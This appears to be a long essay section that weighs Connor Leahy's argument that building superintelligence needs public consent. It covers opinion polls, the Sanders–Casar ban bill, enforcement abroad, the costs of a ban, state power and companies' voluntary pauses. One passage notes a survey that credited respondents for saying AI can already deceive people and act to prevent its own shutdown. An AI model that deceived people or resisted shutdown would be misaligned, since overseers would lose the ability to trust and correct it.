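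*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31 points, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. Worry about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses did not consistently fall. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

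These results help Leahy against critics who say talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. They also make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines alone could produce a majority for a ban. But they confirm that extinction was not people's main worry in 2024. Opinion may have changed since then. By September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

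Low salience is a bigger problem for Leahy's campaigning than for his argument, because someone who rarely thinks about a risk has not agreed to it. Low salience does undermine the idea that the public is already demanding a ban.

### What the respondents know

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked Americans whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. 5% said yes, 37% said no, and 54% said they did not know enough to say. Polls that do not offer that last answer may record opinions that people form on the spot.

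While describing his talks with American lawmakers, Leahy said that most people have never heard of these problems. As a claim about the public, this may be too strong. ITIF found in 2024 that 40% of UK adults did not know that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence, which suggests that many others did, though they may not have understood the danger.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, Bryson Gillette scored respondents out of 16 on their knowledge of what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never exist, compared with 49% of low scorers. Knowledge alone may not explain this gap, because the test partly measured whether people had accepted the warnings about AI. Respondents scored higher if they answered that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Those who rated their own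 knowledge as advanced or expert were less opposed, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the wording of the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with the statement, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The two groups differ in too many ways to show that knowledge reduces concern, but the comparison does not support the idea that everyone who learns more will agree with Leahy.

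Leahy's claims that the public is ignorant about AGI and that it has said no are compatible, but the first weakens the evidence for the second. Public ignorance is enough to show that the companies lack informed consent, so he does not need polls for that part of premise 4. He does need them to show that the public has said no. The polls are good evidence that people dislike the present course, but weaker evidence that they have considered a ban on superintelligence and chosen it.

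Deliberative polls are meant to close this gap. The organisers recruit a representative sample, survey it, and give everyone balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts before answering the same survey again. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI in October 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. But the poll covered how chatbots should behave, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

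Members of a forum on superintelligence would have to consider hard trade-offs, such as how much delay in curing diseases they would accept for a lower risk of extinction. They would also need briefing material that both Leahy and the companies considered fair. Their verdict would be much better evidence of what an informed public wants than a 60% result in a YouGov poll. However, 1,500 people could not consent on behalf of everyone else, just as a chatbot's subscribers cannot.

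## Who may decide for everyone

Nobody can get consent from eight billion people, so Leahy's argument depends on an institution with the authority to accept or refuse the risk on their behalf. A democratic decision can bind people who disagree with it, because they had a vote and can vote again. For example, governments build motorways despite objections from people who live beside the route.

Asking the public for its opinion is much weaker than letting it decide. Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, write in *AGI and Democracy* (2023) that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever invites the input has already set the agenda. A company could ask its users how a chatbot should discuss religion, and follow their advice exactly, without asking them whether to build the chatbot's successor. Lazar and Pascal think the more basic question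 is whether the public wants AGI at all. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can stop a technology. If the public did choose AGI, they would want a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones, because otherwise the investors spending billions would set the agenda.

They argue that even a safe and obedient AGI could end democracy, because people would hand it more and more of the work of governing. This worries them more than extinction does. A reader who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible may therefore still have a reason to want a vote.

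In December 2025 Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal MP, told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the country's national consultation on AI strategy had drawn more than 11,000 comments. He asked how to make citizen participation a permanent part of AI safety policy. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Gabriel Alfour answered him, not Leahy, and the chair allowed thirty seconds. Alfour said that education came first, and that people should have a say in "the decisions of deploying systems". In that short time he suggested no way of doing this. Deployment is also too late a stage by the account of Leahy, who was on the same side and told the hearing that by the time anyone sees a superintelligence, it is too late to act.

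### What Leahy and ControlAI ask for

Leahy testified to Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications in April 2026. He asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction, to begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, and to monitor and plan for the threat.

ControlAI has also been drafting a ban for the United States. Leahy told Modern CTO that it would make even a failed attempt to build superintelligence a crime, as with a nuclear bomb. The draft borrows its definition from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Leahy paraphrases the definition as covering autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He admits that this is broad, but says it has to be because nobody knows where the line is. He also wants a "trust-but-verify" regime in which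 the United States and China could each check that the other was not building superintelligence.

A broad definition leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. Alfour told the MPs that more and more things would count as precursors, because superintelligence gets easier to build over time. No legislature could vote on every addition, so officials would make many of the decisions that Leahy wants to take away from companies. Legislatures routinely delegate such decisions, but they need to keep the power to overrule the officials.

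ControlAI seeks support mostly by briefing legislators one at a time. It says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, including 34 briefed by one employee in February 2026. Those legislators did not necessarily endorse its position. Leahy says even the British coalition of over 100 members of Parliament is calling for binding regulation, which could mean much less than a ban. He estimates that over 80% of the people he meets in Washington leave a half-hour meeting alarmed, but they have heard only one side, and politicians have reasons to be polite to visitors.

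### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, *Time* published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), in which ControlAI's founder urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

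Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second definition would include AGI, so the bill is wider than the ban Leahy now describes. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call reports in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

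Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. The bill bans any system with a "precursor" trait, and the first trait it lists is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet its sponsors say that today's models can automate AI research. This is a serious drafting problem for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence but keep current chatbots, as Leahy told the MPs he does.

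The bill's sponsors said when they announced it that the future of humanity should not be left to a handful of companies. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future". The bill provides for no popular vote; Congress would ban superintelligence, and a department with expert advisers would decide about less powerful systems. The bill would still pass Lazar and Pascal's test, because elected representatives would be deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. A later Congress could repeal the ban, which makes it less permanent than the sponsors say but more consistent with an argument from consent.

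In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In November Casar said a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI might win Republican support in the next Congress. The original bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

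*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the ban's supporters also want Democratic presidential candidates to take up the issue. An election fought partly over superintelligence would come close to the collective consent that Häggström proposes.

### Whether governments have already said yes

One reply to Leahy is that AI companies already have permission from the people entitled to give it. Most activities, such as running a bakery, are lawful because no legislature has forbidden them, and people don't usually say they lack democratic authorisation. Governments know about the race to superintelligence, and some are encouraging it. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America would keep its lead over China, and he repeated his opposition to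 a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Americans elected him and can elect someone else next time. In Canada, the MP Luc Thériault complained that the minister for AI had promised to emphasise the technology's economic benefits over regulation.

Leahy can reply that a president who hopes to win a race has not thereby decided that a risk of extinction is worth running. Trump may not believe in the risk. Authorising a danger involves weighing it, as a nuclear regulator does before issuing a licence. Until recently, most legislators could not have weighed this one. Leahy says that at least 90% of the members of Congress, staff and others he speaks to had never heard of superintelligence or knew only the word.

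This reply gets weaker as more legislators learn about the issue. It will prove little if Congress lets the Sanders–Casar bill lapse, because most bills lapse. But if Congress debated the risk of extinction and then voted to let the work continue, it would have authorised the work, at least for Americans. Leahy could no longer say that nobody had made the decision, and would have to argue that it was wrong.

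### The costs of a ban

A ban would also harm people who never agreed to it. Suppose a more powerful AI would have found a cure for a cancer five years sooner. Patients who died of that cancer in the meantime would have lost their lives to a policy others chose for them, and everyone else would have lost whatever growth the technology would have brought. If companies need consent to impose a risk, it is hard to see why legislators don't need it too.

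Leahy usually answers that this confuses two kinds of AI. He says that when companies hear that superintelligence is dangerous, they ask whether the critic opposes AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures and helps medical researchers. He compares this to asking someone who fears nuclear weapons whether they oppose electricity. Casar likewise says his bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for "medical breakthroughs".

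The distinction protects specialised tools like AlphaFold. But some cures may depend on a general system more powerful than today's, and the distinction does not help patients who need those cures. Supporters of a ban cannot say that they are merely declining to help these patients, because a ban uses force to stop others from helping.

A better reply is that a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible. If evidence emerged that superintelligence was safe, a legislature could repeal the ban, though too late for some patients. But the objection shows that building and banning both impose losses on people who disagree, so unanimous consent is impossible and somebody has to choose between the two sets of losses. That is a good reason for an accountable public body to make the choice instead of a company. It doesn't settle what the body should choose, and a well-informed public might decide that faster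 cures were worth some risk.

### Rivals and the right of self-defence

Canadian voters cannot forbid AI development in China. Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, asked whether a treaty without Russia or China would leave Canada watching while its adversaries continued. Senator Duncan Wilson thought it was to some extent already too late to contain the technology. He said that stopping the companies in one group of countries would be "like squeezing Jell-O", because the work would move somewhere less cautious.

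Alfour replied to Barrett that until superintelligence is built, countries do gain from having stronger AI than their rivals, so the race is real and only an international agreement can stop it. Once it is built, Alfour argued, everyone loses, including the country that built it, because nobody can control it. If every government believed this, none would want to win the race, but Trump's speech suggests that the US government does not believe it.

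Leahy told Wilson he wanted a verification regime that would include American allies and then, he hoped, potentially hostile nations. He said "we should reserve the right to self-defence" against those who refused to comply, as with weapons of mass destruction. Later in the hearing he mentioned sanctions "or other means", and said that only law enforcement and the military had the force to stop development.

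This is consistent with his principle, since people may defend themselves without an attacker's consent. If a foreign project threatened to kill Canadians, approval from the project's own government would not make the threat acceptable to them. Likewise, if the US Congress voted to permit superintelligence, Canadians could still object that nobody had asked them. Permission would therefore need agreement among many countries, but any country can start by banning the work at home.

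Self-defence is much harder to justify in practice. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, exposing millions of people to a danger they had not accepted either. The evidence might also be poor. Leahy told the MPs that people probably won't recognise the first superintelligence until it is too late, so a government that wanted to act in time would have to attack on suspicion. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

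Inspections would reduce the guesswork. Leahy pointed out that countries can watch for nuclear weapons because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build and hide. Data centres offer inspectors some of the same advantages, but software does not, and he conceded that export controls on it had not worked very well.

An agreement has some support. Representative Ro Khanna called for one with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February. Anyone can safely make such a promise while no treaty exists.

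### Handing power to the state

If police and soldiers enforce a ban, whoever commands them gains power over a very important technology. In February 2024, Leahy debated the broader question of control with Guillaume Verdon, who used the name Beff Jezos when he founded effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of rapid technological progress. According to the description of ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), Verdon emphasises the dangers of too much legislation and centralised control, while Leahy stresses the need for regulation. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Verdon wants AGI to arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

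In his debate with Jezos, Leahy started from the idea that society has to limit competition. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz connects this idea with the social contract and the state's monopoly on violence, under which people can argue in peace because the law stops them from fighting. Mowshowitz dismisses the accusation that Leahy was calling for violence, but thinks he made a tactical mistake by raising the subject.

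Verdon's worry applies to a real government. An episode of the podcast EconTalk discusses a dispute in which the US Department of War wanted Anthropic's Claude to be available for "all lawful use", while the company wanted further limits in the contract. The episode also covers autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A government with the sole power to license advanced AI might exempt its own projects, and it could use national security as an excuse to keep them secret.

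Leahy would reply that he wants nobody, including governments, to have superintelligence, because he thinks no government could control it. To achieve that, a ban would have to bind the military. According to its summary, the Sanders–Casar bill applies the ban to every "person or entity", but the summary contains nothing specific about military projects.

Leaving the companies alone would not keep power away from the state either. AI Now Institute's *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State* argues that the Trump administration and large technology companies are consolidating power together. Spreading the technology as widely as possible might stop this consolidation, but if Leahy is right about the danger, it would also make a catastrophe impossible to prevent. Alfour wants to limit the release of open models.

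The objection is still strong on enforcement. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres need not threaten anyone's liberty. But if building superintelligence gets easier, as Alfour expects, inspectors would eventually have to watch much smaller operations, and a ban would become more intrusive the longer it lasted.

### Whether those giving the warning speak for the public

The people who warn about extinction are a small and unusual group. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this complaint about the academic study of existential risk. They point out that its main centres are at a few elite universities, that billionaires and millionaires provide much of its money, and that its best-known works rest on minority moral views. These include transhumanism, which favours moving beyond the human body and mind, and the view that vast numbers of possible future people matter as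 much as those alive now. Cremer and Kemp think it is risky to give a tiny minority special influence over the fate of the species. By extension, if it is wrong for Anthropic's managers to decide for everyone, it is not obviously better for ControlAI's staff to do so.

Leahy does not share all of the views that Cremer and Kemp criticise. He told Modern CTO that it was "extremely sociopathic" to see humans as a stepping stone to machines. He warns about the deaths of living people, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. They also fault Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a leading book in the field, for recommending research into safe AGI instead of moratoria or surveys of citizens. On that point they are closer to Leahy than to the people they criticise.

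They would be less happy with his certainty. They describe the case for AI extinction risk as speculative and incomplete, and warn that researchers' preferences and imagination shape which dangers seem most urgent. They want collective deliberation about which risks to take. An unrepresentative group may raise an alarm, as scientists often do, but it should not also decide the response. Leahy accepts this in principle when he says the choice belongs to humanity. But his condition that scientists first learn to control superintelligence would, in practice, give experts a large part in deciding when the public may say yes.

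Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of the existential-risk movement, made much the same complaint as Leahy in 2026, writing in Truthdig that it is "a form of tyranny" for companies to build superintelligence without the people's permission. Leahy thinks the companies are dangerous mainly because they would lose control of their creation, but Torres is just as worried about AI that does what its makers want. Torres argues that Altman and Amodei hope to become digital "posthumans", and that if they succeeded, a small elite would entrench its power while humanity as we know it died out.

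Torres also recommends boycotts and objects to much about existing AI, including AI-generated junk on the internet, surveillance and the use of people's work without payment. Leahy enjoys many current AI products and told the senators that disengagement was the wrong solution. Torres concludes from AI's unpopularity that voters would probably end the whole enterprise, which is a stronger claim than the polls support.

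### Limits that companies set for themselves

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

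If the companies stopped before their systems became dangerous, there would be no risk of extinction for anyone to accept or refuse. Companies can also act in weeks, while the Sanders–Casar bill may never get a vote. A critic who cares about safety should welcome such a stop, even if the companies make the decision themselves.

But a company that sets its own limit can lift it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people with a kindly master are still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The public is in a similar position if its safety depends on Anthropic choosing to keep its limit. Under OpenAI's proposal, the laboratories would agree on the limits among themselves, and outsiders would have no say in what counted as an adequate safeguard. Casar says that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other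 industry".

Earlier promises give some reason for doubt. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta said they would halt development in similar circumstances. In September 2026 the bill's sponsors complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. Anthropic's delay is at least a step, although Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

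Cappelletti reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were at odds with Trump because they wanted more government oversight. Leahy should welcome this too, since it is part of what he told Docker an executive caught in the race should do. However, their companies have kept building in the meantime.

Torres recalls that in 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Altman explained that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held the elections.
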